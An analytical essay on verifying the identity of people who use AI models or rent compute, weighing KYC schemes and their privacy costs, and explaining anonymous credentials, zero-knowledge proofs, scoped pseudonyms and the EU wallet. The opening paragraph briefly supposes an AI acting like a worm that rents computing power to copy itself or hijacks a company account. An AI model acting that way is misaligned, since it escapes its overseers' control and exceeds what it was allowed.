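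Egan and Heim also raise the possibility that a customer could itself be an AI, such as a model that behaves like a computer worm and tries to rent more computing power, perhaps to copy itself. Requiring every customer to be a genuine legal entity would block the simplest version of this, without anyone having to prove that a human had done wrong. It would not stop an AI that had taken over a real company's account.

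Even if an agent's owner has been verified, a court would have to establish whether that person ordered the harm or only failed to supervise the agent.

### Compute customers and model users

Egan and Heim limited their scheme to the development of frontier models and left everyday use for later work. Several of their best arguments depend on that limit. An order large enough to matter involves thousands of chips and costs tens of millions of dollars. The customer usually negotiates it with a sales team, which may already check that the customer can pay. Egan and Heim expected most customers to be either far below the threshold or well above it.

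More than a billion people use AI models, and a company may know most of its users only by an email address or phone number. Even a check that wrongly rejected only one honest person in a thousand would produce a million complaints among a billion chatbot users. The same error rate would produce one complaint in a cloud industry with a thousand large customers.

The threshold does not transfer well either. Training a frontier model always runs up a large bill, but someone planning an attack with a chatbot might need only a few short answers. The nearest equivalent is to check the heaviest users. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a plan by the chip company NVIDIA to apply know-your-customer screening to "users with high output needs". This could expose someone running a large automated operation but would miss someone who asks one dangerous question.

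Egan and Heim's assurance that nobody needs to read the customer's data does not apply to AI model access either, because AI companies have to inspect requests to detect misuse.

Other arguments for verifying cloud customers also apply to model users. A provider can cut off a model account as quickly as a cloud account, as long as the model stays on the provider's servers. Ownership checks make as much sense for a company buying access to a model as for one renting chips. Enforcing bans matters more for models, because a chatbot user can open another account far more easily than a cloud customer can arrange another $50 million order.

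Tiered access narrows the gap between the two cases. In April 2026 OpenAI planned to expand its cyber programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, which is more than the handful of developers Egan and Heim had in mind but still a tiny fraction of the billion. Their claim that the burden would fall on few people, most of them able to bear it, therefore reasonably supports checks on users who want unusually dangerous abilities, but it does not justify asking every chatbot user for a passport. Supporters of universal checks have to rely on deterrence, bans and evidence, and show that the benefits outweigh the burden on a very large number of harmless users.

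### The open-weight objection

Opponents point out that anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without showing identification. They argue that a sensible criminal would do this, and the identity checks would burden honest people instead. This objection applies only partly to the compute scheme, because training a new frontier model would still require a very large order. Running a downloaded model would usually fall below the threshold.

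Supporters of identity checks reply that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are less dangerous than the models behind the checks. In a draft announcement quoted by Fortune (2026), Anthropic described Claude Mythos as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but Epoch AI, an independent research group, examined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and judged Mythos Preview a major advance in exploit development, the work of turning a known weakness into a working attack. While such a gap lasts, a criminal who uses an open-weight model to avoid the check gets a less capable tool.

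The companies expect each lead they have over widely available models to be temporary. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations in April 2026, it told ITPro and other outlets that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". OpenAI had predicted in February that many cyber-capable models, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available. Both companies gave this as a reason to hurry. If verified defenders get the strongest tools first, they can repair software before attackers have comparable ones. When open-weight models catch up, the companies can repeat the process with a newer model.

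This reply depends on developers keeping the weights of their best models private. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* states this condition explicitly and argues that wide access to weaker systems doesn't justify letting everyone download a frontier one. If even one developer published the weights of a leading model, the gap between widely available systems and frontier ones would close.

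It also depends on defenders using the time well. Anthropic itself warned that securing the world's software might take years, while AI capabilities would advance substantially within months. Defenders may therefore still be fixing old systems when the next wave of attackers arrives. Even so, a few months can be valuable in cybersecurity, because attackers can no longer use a flaw against anyone who has installed the fix. The same head start would achieve less in biology, where few fixes are that quick. A new vaccine, for example, can take much longer to develop and distribute than a software update.

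## The case against central identity stores

Most opponents of central identity stores formed their views in older disputes. Digital-rights groups have fought laws that make websites check visitors' ages, and cryptocurrency advocates have fought identity rules for banks. Few of them have written about frontier models, and their arguments don't all apply equally well to these models.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns and litigates for civil liberties online, opposes every law that requires age checks and explains why at length in its *Age Verification and Age Gating Resource Guide* (2026). Writing for Coin Center, a non-profit that promotes favourable rules for cryptocurrencies, Van Valkenburgh and Miers make a similar case about banking in *Tear Down this Walled Garden* (2025). They want a new identity system built partly on blockchains, so they have an interest in showing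 that the present one works badly.

### Losses that fall on the user

Nobody can replace a stolen face or date of birth, and the victims of a breach did not choose the firm that exposed their data. Anthropic and OpenAI picked Persona, and a user who objects cannot choose another vendor and can only go without whatever requires the check. SC Media reported that users had criticised Persona's retention policies and its ties to Peter Thiel, who has invested in both Persona and Anthropic.

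EFF's *Why Isn’t Online Age Verification Just Like Showing Your ID In Person?* (2025) adds that a single online check can involve two or three outside firms, and that many age-check laws give victims no right to sue if one of those firms loses their data. In person, by contrast, a bartender who glances at a licence keeps no copy. EFF concludes that companies should not collect identity documents just to let people use lawful services.

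Companies also have less reason to prevent a breach when some of the harm falls on others. This Week in Security's *Papers, please* reports that academics warn that, without strict data-protection rules, many firms will choose central storage because it is easier than separating people's identities from the services they use.

Van Valkenburgh and Miers point out that criminals can also use stolen identity details to get past other companies' checks. A breach at one vendor therefore makes every other vendor's check a little less reliable.

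Vendors reply that they delete most of the data quickly. Persona, for example, erases the images from OpenAI's age checks within seven days, after which they cannot be stolen. EFF doubts such promises because users cannot confirm them. When the chat platform Discord made one, EFF's *Discord Voluntarily Pushes Mandatory Age Verification Despite Recent Data Breach* (2026) objected that platforms keep their software closed and allow few audits. The lack of proof is a fair complaint, but it does not show that the promises are false. Independent security audits would partly address it.

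Deleting documents promptly also gives no protection against an intruder who copies them as they arrive, as appears to have happened at the vendor IDScan.net. Mike Masnick notes in Techdirt's *Hackers Had A Live Feed Of Every ID This Verification Company Scanned* (2026) that the company had advertised its security certifications. He goes too far in concluding that no age check can be safe, because some vendors estimate a user's age on the user's own phone, and the picture never leaves it. EFF makes the more careful claim that no available method is entirely private, fully accurate and usable by everyone. But an age estimate made on a phone does not help a company that wants the user's name.

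Supporters of identity checks cannot rely heavily on deletion, because lasting bans and later investigations need records. For age checks, prompt deletion is a good answer to the argument about irreversible harm, but that argument is still strong for checks meant to trace misuse.

### Asking without giving a name

EFF also values anonymity for its own sake. Survivors of domestic abuse hide from people who might track them online, and whistleblowers need to avoid retaliation. If people ask certain questions only when nobody can trace the questions to them, requiring names will stop some of them from asking. This harm occurs even if the identity store never leaks.

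Fight for the Future (2026), another digital-rights group, applies this argument to AI. The group says chatbots may overtake search engines as the main way people look things up, so identity checks on them would affect people doing everyday tasks. Some of those tasks are very private. Transformer's *Child safety vs privacy*, an article about age checks for AI, describes evidence that many teenagers discuss suicide with chatbots. An adult might ask whether a lump could be cancer, or how to leave a violent partner without losing custody of the children.

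Subscribers who pay by card have already given a name to a payment company, and often a phone number to the AI company, so an identity check removes less of their anonymity than EFF's argument suggests. It still removes some. A bank can cancel a card, and a card payment does not include a picture of the customer's face. The payment also identifies only the payer, who may not be the person typing the questions. People on free plans have given no card details, and EFF notes that close to 20% of US households have no credit card.

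In *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) examined the websites and apps of nine AI chat services. Several of the providers passed conversation titles, prompts or screenshots to outside companies, often with a persistent identifier that could link them to a user. Some also let anyone who had the link, including trackers, open whole conversations. These leaks make a verified name more dangerous to keep on file, though they could also be read as a sign that there is little anonymity left to protect. Someone could lose their job if a conversation title were tied to their passport rather than to a random code.

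Companies can also reply that they check only a minority of users. That greatly reduces the harm, but users cannot know beforehand which questions will get their accounts flagged, so a novelist researching poisons might decide not to ask. Nobody seems to have measured how often people hold back questions from chatbots for this reason.

The anonymity argument is therefore strongest against universal checks and weakest against programmes like OpenAI's Daybreak, because professionals who apply for special access have usually already decided to work under their own names.

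### What US courts have settled

In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets in Ohio opposing a school tax. State law required her name on them, but some left it off, and she was fined $100. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the leading US case on anonymous speech, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the law violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and described anonymity as "a shield from the tyranny of the majority". Ohio had argued that its rule helped prevent fraud and libel. According to the FEC's *McIntyre v. Ohio*, a summary by the US election regulator, the Court answered that the state already had other laws against both. The Court distinguished Ohio's sweeping rule from the narrower duty to report campaign spending, which it had allowed in an earlier case.

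Opponents of identity checks could likewise argue that governments can punish AI misuse directly and limit identification to narrow, high-risk uses. However, a person who asks a chatbot a question is closer to a reader than to an author like McIntyre.

The U.S. Supreme Court has since allowed a state to burden readers and viewers. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), six of the nine justices upheld a Texas law that requires some commercial websites to verify that visitors are adults, using government ID or records of transactions such as a mortgage. The law covers sites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. The majority reasoned that children have no right to see such material, that a state may demand proof of age to keep them out, and that the burden on adults is incidental. It therefore applied a fairly lenient test, which did not require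 Texas to choose the method that restricted speech least.

Justice Clarence Thomas, who wrote the majority opinion in *Paxton*, had written separately thirty years earlier in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Comm'n* that the First Amendment, as originally understood, protected anonymous political leaflets (Thomas, 1995). In *Paxton* he answered the privacy objection by saying that websites and their vendors "have every incentive to assure users of their privacy". Justice Elena Kagan warned in her dissent that a website operator might sell users' information, or that someone might hack or subpoena it, and that this prospect would deter adults from viewing material they have a right to see. The majority's answer would be more convincing if vendors bore the full cost of a breach.

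The ruling does not settle whether a government could require identification for a general chatbot. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) says it is unclear whether the reasoning extends beyond sexual material. Read broadly, the reasoning might cover laws aimed at other speech that the First Amendment does not protect, such as fraud or incitement. A government could then argue that an identity rule for AI targets help with crimes and burdens everyone else only incidentally.

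Lower courts have yet to resolve the matter. Texas also passed a law requiring age checks for app downloads. A district court blocked it under the strictest test and distinguished *Paxton* (600 Camp, *Verification Redux*, 2026). An appeals court then let the law take effect while the case continued, without giving reasons (Texas Public Radio, *Texas’ app age verification law allowed to go into effect for now*, 2026). In July 2026 the same court revived an age-check requirement in a Texas social media law (Dinzeo, *Fifth Circuit revives parts of Texas youth online-safety law*, 2026). It did not base that decision on anonymity either. A student organisation and its fellow plaintiffs had no standing to sue (Mealey's, *Split 5th Circuit Affirms One Injunction, Vacates Another*, 2026).

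None of these cases stops OpenAI or Anthropic from running checks voluntarily, because the First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies. The cases would matter a great deal if Congress passed the GUARD Act, which would cover everyone who uses a chatbot.

### People without the right documents

If a company makes an identity check a condition of access, some honest people will lose the service because they cannot pass it. EFF reports that about 15 million adult US citizens have no driving licence, and that another 34.5 million have no licence or state ID showing their current name and address. OpenAI's organisation check also accepts passports and several other documents, so the more relevant figure is EFF's count of 2.6 million people with no government photo ID at all, roughly 1% of adult citizens.

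The number excluded in practice is probably higher, since owning a document does not guarantee a match. EFF says that 43% of transgender Americans lack documents with the correct name or gender, so a check may force them to reveal an old name. Face-matching software can fail to match people with facial differences, and people with limited mobility may be unable to make the movements that some systems require as proof of a live person. A refugee could also be excluded if they live where OpenAI offers its services but hold a passport from a country that its check does not support.

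The companies currently check a minority of users, so the number of people locked out is likely to be small. If the checks became universal, a 1% exclusion rate among a billion users would shut out ten million people.

Companies could also offer other ways to verify identity, such as an in-person appointment or a reference from an employer. OpenAI's current rules are hard to defend on this point because they allow no manual override and, for some consumers, no exceptions. But this is an argument against requiring documents and has little to do with storing them, since deleting passport images quickly would not help someone who has no passport.

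### New uses for old records

A company can reuse identity records with little effort, so opponents conclude that the public should judge an identity store by what future managers and governments might do with it, as well as by its original purpose. EFF warns that systems built to scan faces for age checks could easily be used for more invasive tracking.

Van Valkenburgh and Miers draw their examples from finance. Authorities in Xinjiang used transaction data to find Uyghur Muslims who had stopped buying alcohol or cigarettes, which they treated as a sign of religious devotion. In 2022 Canadian banks froze the accounts of people involved in protests against COVID-19 lockdowns, on government instructions and without a court process. The authorities used purchase records in the first case and control over accounts in the second, and verified names let them act against particular people. Neither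 case depended on stolen or copied passports. An AI company can likewise hold its users' verified names and conversations and control their accounts.

The US cloud proposal shows that the purpose of collecting data can expand before anyone collects it, since an effort aimed at foreign hackers was later extended to cover AI training. Whether that was overreach is debatable because the new risk was real, but a customer who had agreed to the first purpose would have had no say in the second.

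Deleting identity data is the best protection against new uses of it, because a new manager cannot reuse data that no longer exists. Contracts and privacy laws can also limit new uses, but companies can revise their policies and legislators can change the law.

Only a minority of users face checks, but that is less reassuring here than elsewhere. A store of only flagged users is small, but every entry comes with a reason for suspicion, so police might find it more useful than a list of everyone.

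### Who gets past the check

The last argument is that a determined attacker can get past the checks by buying a verified account, borrowing someone's passport or forging a document, while ordinary users hand over their own documents. If so, most of the data collected comes from the people who least need watching.

Van Valkenburgh and Miers support this with the record of identity checks in banking. The United Nations has estimated that authorities seize or freeze about 0.2% of the criminal money in the financial system. The economist Ronald Pol put the figure at 0.1% and thought even this overstated the checks' effect, since most seizures result from other police work, such as drug raids. Banks and other firms spend about $300 billion a year on compliance worldwide. That total is a rough estimate extrapolated from surveys in countries that produce a little over a third of the world's output.

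They also argue that AI is making forgery easier, citing a Bloomberg report that suspected North Korean hackers used ChatGPT to draft a fake South Korean military identity card. A convincing picture is not enough to pass a check that requires a physical document and a live selfie, but it suggests that documents are becoming easier to fake.

Supporters can answer that seizures are the wrong measure, because a check succeeds when it deters a criminal from trying. Van Valkenburgh and Miers accept that this is reasonable, but respond that bank checks seem to deter the wrong people. The World Bank warned in 2008 that poorly applied rules helped exclude millions of low-income people from formal banking, while organised criminals moved to more complex channels.

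This is good evidence that professional criminals adapt, but it applies only partly to AI. Money launderers have many ways to move cash. Only a few companies offer the most capable models, so an attacker who fails their checks has fewer alternatives, at least until open-weight models catch up. Supporters of identity checks also expect them to work best on amateurs, and figures about organised crime are weak evidence of how amateurs behave. The argument considerably weakens the claim that identity checks will keep out skilled attackers, but it has less effect on the claim that they will discourage a reckless student.

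Opponents of central stores disagree about what should replace them. Van Valkenburgh and Miers would still let banks establish facts about their customers, such as whether someone is on a sanctions list, but customers would carry the proof themselves. The issuer could not track where people used the proof, and no single server would become a "honeypot", a store so valuable that thieves are bound to target it. EFF accepts that such cryptographic methods are promising, but argues that they cannot make a law acceptable if it requires people to prove something about themselves before they may read or speak.

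## The case for anonymous credentials, and how they work

Supporters of anonymous credentials accept that an AI company may need to know certain things about a customer, such as whether they are an adult or whether the company has banned them before. They argue that the company can find this out without seeing a passport. Under their proposal, a separate body called the issuer checks each person once and signs a digital credential. The person keeps the credential on their phone and uses it to prove single facts to AI companies without revealing their name, face or identity document. The issuer does not learn where the person uses the credential.

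### From Chaum to personhood credentials

The idea of anonymous credentials dates back to *Security Without Identification* (Chaum, 1985). Chaum warned that computers would combine records of everyday purchases into files on people's habits and associations. Organisations could match their records because they all identified a customer by the same name, birth date or identity number. Chaum proposed that people use a different code number, or pseudonym, with each organisation. They would carry a small computer that could transfer a fact from one pseudonym to another, so that a shop could confirm a customer's good credit without learning the customer's pseudonym at the credit agency.

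Chaum thought this would also protect organisations. An "is-a-person" body would take a thumbprint from each applicant and give each person only one signature, which would stop anyone from posing as several customers. Holding less sensitive data would leave organisations with less to lose in a leak. Chaum saw little danger in the thumbprint file because its keeper could not link the prints to anything their owners did. His view now looks optimistic, since a thief could use stolen prints elsewhere.

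*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024), whose authors included researchers at OpenAI and Microsoft, revived the proposal in response to AI. A personhood credential proves only that its holder is a real person. An issuer must give each person at most one, and its use must be untraceable even if the issuer and the websites share all their records. The argument assumes that an AI system cannot turn up in person to enrol and cannot break modern cryptography. The second assumption holds only if certain mathematical problems stay hard for machines as well as people.

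The personhood credentials paper focuses mainly on the threat of fake accounts on social media, but one of its hypothetical examples is an AI company, Likeness Labs, whose customers make talking video avatars. Some customers use the avatars for extortion, then open new accounts after the company suspends them. Identity checks would conflict with the company's promise of anonymity, and some honest customers want to keep their legal names private. With personhood credentials, the company could limit how many avatars each person makes and suspend the credential of anyone it catches. It still could not check whether an avatar showed the customer's own face, because the credential contains no legal identity.

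More recent schemes let people prove other facts about themselves. In *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an approved institution checks a person and signs the result. The person can then prove, without giving a name, that they have passed a know-your-customer check or are not under sanctions. The scheme uses this proof to tie an AI agent to a verified human. *πCreds* (Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to read someone's authenticated emails, code or financial records and issue a credential stating a conclusion, such as expertise in a product. A security researcher might use something similar to prove experience without showing private code. Breckenridge and colleagues also studied how people could manipulate their data to earn a misleading credential, which attackers would surely try if the credential unlocked a hacking model.

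### Signing something the signer cannot see

A digital signature is a number that only the signer can compute, using a private key, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. An ordinary signature would not protect the holder's privacy, because the issuer could keep a copy next to the holder's name and recognise it when a website's operator later asked about it.

Chaum solved this with the blind signature, which he compared to an envelope lined with carbon paper. The person seals a slip of paper inside, and the issuer signs the outside without opening it. The carbon paper transfers the signature to the slip. When the person later presents the slip, the issuer can confirm its own signature but cannot tell which envelope the slip came from.

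The digital version uses arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Real systems use a fixed number hundreds of digits long, but this example uses 33. The issuer signs a number by raising it to a secret power, 7, and anyone can check the signature by raising it to a public power, 3.

1. The person wants a signature on the number 5 and picks a random blinding number, 2. They compute 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7, and send the issuer 7.
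2. The issuer checks the person's passport and signs the 7. The result of 7⁷ leaves a remainder of 28, which the issuer sends back.
3. The person divides 28 by the blinding number and gets 14. This is the issuer's signature on 5, exactly as if the issuer had signed 5 directly.
4. A website receives 5 and 14. It computes 14³ = 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5, so the signature is genuine.

The issuer has seen only 7 and 28, and the website only 5 and 14. The issuer cannot link the two pairs, because other messages could also have arrived as 7, such as the number 2 with a blinding number of 26. With full-sized numbers, practically every possible message has a blinding number that fits, so even unlimited computing power would not reveal the right message. The protection against forgery is weaker, because it relies on a calculation that would take any known computer too long. A future breakthrough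 could therefore let people forge these signatures, but it would not identify those who had used them.

An issuer that signs blind still controls what its signature means. Chaum's bank had a separate signature for each value of banknote, so a customer could not turn a one-dollar note into a hundred-dollar one. An identity issuer could likewise reserve one key for certifying that someone passed an identity check.

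### Showing one fact and hiding the rest

Mobile driving licences already let holders choose which facts to reveal, which is called selective disclosure. For each fact on the licence, the licensing authority adds a random number and computes a hash, a short fingerprint that nobody can feasibly turn back into the original. It then signs the list of hashes. To prove that they are over 18, the holder reveals that fact and its random number. The website recomputes the hash and checks that it is on the signed list, without learning the holder's name or address.

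This method hides facts, but the signature and the phone's public key are the same every time, so two websites that compare records can recognise the same licence. Frigo and shelat (2024), in *Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA*, describe a more serious flaw: the issuing authority can work with a website to identify the visitor. They add that this has delayed the use of mobile licences for some purposes.

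Anonymous credentials avoid the problem because the holder gives a zero-knowledge proof instead of showing the signature. Such a proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

A classic example comes from Claus Schnorr. Ann has a secret number *x* and has published *y* = *g*ˣ, in a number system where nobody can feasibly work out *x* from *y*. To prove she knows *x*, she picks a random number *k* and sends *t* = *g*ᵏ. The checker replies with a random challenge, *c*. Ann answers with *z* = *k* + *cx*, and the checker confirms that *g*ᶻ = *t* × *y*ᶜ. An impostor could prepare a *t* that works for one guessed challenge, but would almost certainly receive a different one. Ann's answer does not reveal *x*, because the random *k* masks it. In practice, her phone computes the challenge from a hash of its own message, so she can send the whole proof at once.

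The holder of a credential keeps secret the issuer's signature and any facts they want to hide. In 2001, Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya designed a signature that made such proofs reasonably practical and let people reuse a credential without their uses being linked. According to Frigo and shelat, each use still needed several hundred slow calculations. A later family of signatures called BBS is much faster. When Frigo and shelat tested one version on an ordinary computer, it took about 10 milliseconds to prove 3 facts from a credential containing 100, and 8 milliseconds to check the proof. Each proof uses new random numbers, so two proofs from the same person look unrelated.

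### Proofs from documents people already have

Licensing authorities do not sign licences with BBS. Many own signing equipment that supports only older methods, and the Google researchers Frigo and shelat found through informal interviews that the authorities seemed unwilling or unable to replace it. The researchers therefore built a system, now called Longfellow, that works with existing mobile driving licences.

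Longfellow treats the checking of a licence as one long calculation. The phone runs the calculation privately and proves that it came out right. The proof covers four points:

- The authority's signature on the licence is genuine.
- The fact that the holder is showing appears in the licence.
- The licence is valid today.
- The secure chip named in the licence has just signed a message for this particular session.

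The website learns which authority signed the licence and one fact about the holder, such as "over 18". It does not see the licence, the authority's signature or the phone's key.

The chip is there to prevent copying, since a key locked inside a phone is much harder to copy than a file. Frigo and shelat call large-scale abuse the most critical obstacle to anonymous credentials, because nobody could tell from a proof whether one person or a thousand were using the same credential.

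On a Pixel 6 Pro phone, Longfellow took 1.17 seconds to prove that someone was over 18, and checking the proof took 0.68 seconds. Earlier systems that worked with standard signatures took between 54 seconds and almost three minutes. They also required every issuer and website to trust a set of shared starting values, which Longfellow doesn't need. Crescent, a rival scheme, does much of its work in advance. eid-privacy (2025) reports that this preparation takes 140 seconds and 1.1 gigabytes for each mobile licence, on a workstation rather than a phone.

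Longfellow's proofs are large, at around 300 kilobytes, and its software is complicated. The cryptographer Anja Lehmann, who helped design a version of BBS, regards this complexity as a problem for security, standardisation and certification (*EUDI Wallet & Anonymous Credentials*, 2026). In September 2025, Google's *Longfellow ZK* page listed two independent security reviews as under way.

Passports could also work. Adler and colleagues point out that modern passports have a chip containing signed data, which software can use to generate a proof. An ordinary plastic licence has no such signature. Someone without a chipped passport or a digital licence would still need a person or a company to inspect their document once.

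### One code name per provider

A proof that reveals only "over 18" does not help a company recognise someone it has banned. For that it needs a scoped pseudonym, a fixed code name that the credential yields for one provider:

*P* = *F*(*s*, provider's name)

Here *s* is a secret number on the holder's phone, which the issuer has signed without seeing. *F* is a pseudorandom function, so it always gives the same output for the same inputs, but the output looks random to anyone who does not know *s*. The phone sends *P* along with a zero-knowledge proof that it computed *P* from the secret in a valid credential. Without that proof, a banned user could make up a new secret whenever they wanted a new name.

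Suppose a man passes the issuer's check and tries to open ten accounts with one AI company, using a different email address and phone number for each. His phone computes the same code each time, say 7F3A, so the company could refuse the second account. If it allows all ten, it can see that they belong to one customer. When he uses one to write ransomware, the company blocks 7F3A and closes all ten. If he tries to open an eleventh, his phone produces 7F3A again and the company turns him away, still without knowing his name.

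At a second AI company, the same man appears as C21E. The two companies could compare their full customer lists without finding a match. This protects an honest user who asks one chatbot about an illness and another about a job, but it also lets the ransomware writer join the second company with no record. The companies could agree to put a shared label into the formula instead of their own names. His code would then be the same at both, so both could enforce a ban, but they could also link every honest customer's activity.

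The ban lasts only as long as the user keeps the same secret. Adler and colleagues suggest making credentials expire quickly, which limits the harm from theft and reduces what the issuer must store. But if each renewal came with a new secret, a banned user could escape the ban by waiting for the next renewal. The issuer could require proof that the new credential contains the old secret, but a user could say they can't provide it because they lost their phone. Chaum suggested encrypted backups, with the key divided among trustees whom the owner chooses. Backups would help honest people recover their secrets, but a banned user would have a reason to claim that the backup was lost too.

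Adler and colleagues also want several issuers, so that no single organisation can decide who takes part online. Some issuers could rely on identity documents, others on biometrics or on people vouching for each other, which would help some of the roughly 850 million people with no official ID. But if a company accepts three issuers, one person can obtain three credentials and three code names. Adler and colleagues accept this because an abuser with three code names does far less harm than one with a hundred.

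A mobile driving licence used with Longfellow would not provide such a pseudonym by itself. The authority wrote everything in the licence, so it could recompute any code derived from the licence number and look for it in a company's records. The authority does not know the phone's private key, but the chip uses that key only to make signatures. A separate issuer could solve this by accepting a proof from the licence and then signing a new secret without seeing it. Adler and colleagues describe a similar system, in which a private issuer relies on government IDs to give each person one credential.

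### Who learns what

The table follows one person through the system.

| Who | When the issuer signs the credential | When the person uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The person's identity and that they now have a credential, but not the secret | Nothing, not even that they have used it |
| AI company | Nothing | Which issuer checked the person, their code name, the fact they prove, and everything they type |
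| Another AI company | Nothing | A different code name, if the person goes there too |
| Issuer and AI company, sharing records | Only what the issuer knows | No way to match the code name with the identity |

The issuer may still keep an identity store, because it needs some record of whom it has served to stop people enrolling twice. Adler and colleagues suggest that it record only that someone has used a particular ID number, not which credential they received. If a passport office acts as issuer, it already holds the documents and doesn't need to collect them again. A thief who broke into the issuer would find identities but no conversations, which the AI company would hold under code names.

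An anonymous credential hides only the information that the credential itself would reveal. The AI company can still see the user's internet address and, for most subscribers, the name on a payment card. People also identify themselves in what they type, for example by pasting in a CV. Proving a rare fact can also identify someone, because only a few people could match a proof that the customer works at an approved high-security laboratory in a small country. An AI company that wanted to know less about its users would therefore need to change how it takes payments and keeps logs, as well as how it checks identity.

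The issuer also needs a way to cancel a credential that it cannot recognise. *The End Of Universal Lifelong Identifiers* (Palakodety, 2025) proposes one. Each person sends the organisation running the system a code that stands for their whole set of identifiers without revealing any of them. The organisation publishes compact summaries of two lists, one of valid codes and one of cancelled codes. The person then proves, without showing their code, that it is on the valid list and not on the cancelled list.

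### Counting requests without following the person

Sometimes a company only needs to stop one person from making too many requests. It can then use rate-limit tokens, which reveal less than a pseudonym:

*T* = *F*(*s*, provider's name and time period, *i*), where *i* is a whole number from 1 to *N*

If the limit is 100 requests a day, the phone uses *i* = 1 for the first request, *i* = 2 for the second, and so on. Each token comes with a zero-knowledge proof that the phone used a valid secret and a counter between 1 and 100, without revealing the counter. For a 101st request, the phone would have to reuse a counter. That would produce a token the company had already seen, so the company would refuse the request. The next day, the time period changes and the person gets 100 new tokens.

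The tokens look unrelated, so the company can enforce the limit without building a history of what one person asked. But someone planning an attack might spread the work over many innocent-looking requests, and a company that cannot connect them may miss the pattern. A pseudonym lets the company connect them, so it suits a model with powerful hacking abilities better, while tokens could be enough for looking up facts.

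Privacy Pass, a simpler relative of anonymous credentials, is already widely used. It lets a website accept a token showing that someone it trusts has vouched for the visitor. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, first used it so that people wouldn't have to keep solving puzzles to show they were human. Apple built a version into its devices in 2022, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published Privacy Pass standards in 2024. A token is a few hundred bytes, and a phone can obtain one in the background.

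Each Privacy Pass token works once and carries no pseudonym, so a website cannot tell whether ten tokens came from ten people or from one. Several successors add limits. In one design, an intermediary counts how many tokens a device requests for each website without learning which website it is. Another, Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials, closely follows the formula above, so one visit to the issuer provides a fixed number of unlinkable uses. A third, Anonymous Credit Tokens, gives people a balance to spend over time, which might suit AI companies because a long task costs much more to run than a short question. The last two were still drafts in 2025.

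### Phone wallets and the EU's deadline

Breckenridge and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that credential systems of this general kind had seen limited deployment. The largest efforts so far check people's ages. Google built Longfellow into Google Wallet, its app for payment cards and documents, and named the dating app Bumble as a partner. Slides from an IETF meeting confirm that Bumble accepts Longfellow and mention a second, independent version in development. In July 2025, Germany's Sparkasse savings banks, which have more than 50 million customers, announced an age-check service with Google (Stapelberg, 2025, *We are announcing Sparkasse as our first national credential partner for EU age assurance*). Google gave control of Longfellow to a foundation under Linux Foundation Europe in September 2026. Shelat (2026), in *Our latest Linux Foundation Europe donation will build a more private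 digital world*, explains that this should let others audit and adopt the software without depending on one company.

In a much bigger effort, the European Union requires every member state to offer its residents a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. Under the law, unless the user agrees, the technical framework must not let issuers or anyone else obtain data for tracking how people use their credentials. The framework must also support techniques that ensure unlinkability.

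Cryptographers complain that the wallet's technical design does not meet these requirements. It uses signed lists of hashes, like an ordinary mobile licence, so the issuer's signature and the user's public key can be used to trace the user. To limit this, the design gives each user a batch of single-use copies, each with its own key. Websites can then no longer match a user by comparing records, but the issuer created every copy and can recognise it. Lehmann concludes that this design cannot prevent an issuer and a website from tracking someone together. Lagos (2026), in *Measuring the Performance of Candidate Verifiable Credential Schemes for the EU Digital Identity Wallet*, agrees that current prototypes fail the legal test. The copies also burden the issuing authority, which Frigo and shelat estimate would have to issue thousands of licences to each user.

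| Method | Change needed | Time and size of a proof | Who can link two uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One licence with hashed facts | None | No zero-knowledge proof | Any two websites, or the issuer and a website |
| Single-use copies | Issuers must produce many copies | No zero-knowledge proof | The issuer and a website |
| BBS | New signatures for issuers, and support for phone chips | About 10 milliseconds; 1 kilobyte | Nobody, from the proof alone |
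| Longfellow | New software on phones and websites | About 0.4 to 1.2 seconds; 300 kilobytes | Nobody, from the proof alone |

The EU made this choice because its wallet may use only standardised cryptography from an approved list and must tie each credential to a secure chip. The chips in today's phones support an older signature scheme called ECDSA but not the mathematics behind BBS.

Lehmann and the Google researchers disagree about which part of the system to change. Frigo and shelat designed Longfellow on the assumption that neither phones nor issuers will change soon. Lehmann accepts this for phones, because chips already in use are hard to update. But issuers sign credentials on secure servers that they can upgrade, so she thinks they could adopt BBS while phones continue to use ECDSA. The proof would connect the two and could run outside the secure chip. Each side favours a method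 it helped to create, and both could be right about different issuers. A national government building a new wallet has more freedom than a US state that has already issued mobile licences. Lagos cautions that BBS still slows phones down noticeably.

The EU may adopt zero-knowledge proofs later. According to the wallet's official framework, as quoted in IETF slides, the European Commission is testing them for age checks, and the results could prepare the way for their use in the wallet. A planned version of the EU's age-check specification includes Longfellow as an experimental feature. Until the wallet uses such proofs, a European who proves their age with it will reveal less than someone who uploads a passport, but the government that issued the credential could still trace its use if a website helped.

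### What AI companies accept

OpenAI and Anthropic both require a physical document in their identity checks, and neither accepts an anonymous credential. Yet several OpenAI researchers helped write *Personhood credentials*, which urged policymakers and technologists to work out where such credentials could replace ID checks. The nearest working example may be Kagi, a paid search engine that has let subscribers search with Privacy Pass tokens since 2025. The tokens let Kagi confirm that someone has paid without linking the search to an account.

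Anonymous credentials could already replace some of the AI companies' checks. OpenAI's age check only needs proof that the user is old enough, which Google Wallet can provide. A credential that stated the holder's country of residence would suit Anthropic's location rule better than a passport does. An approved laboratory could give its staff credentials that prove membership without naming them. Lasting bans need a scoped pseudonym, which requires an issuer willing to sign secret numbers for millions of people. No such issuer yet serves AI companies.

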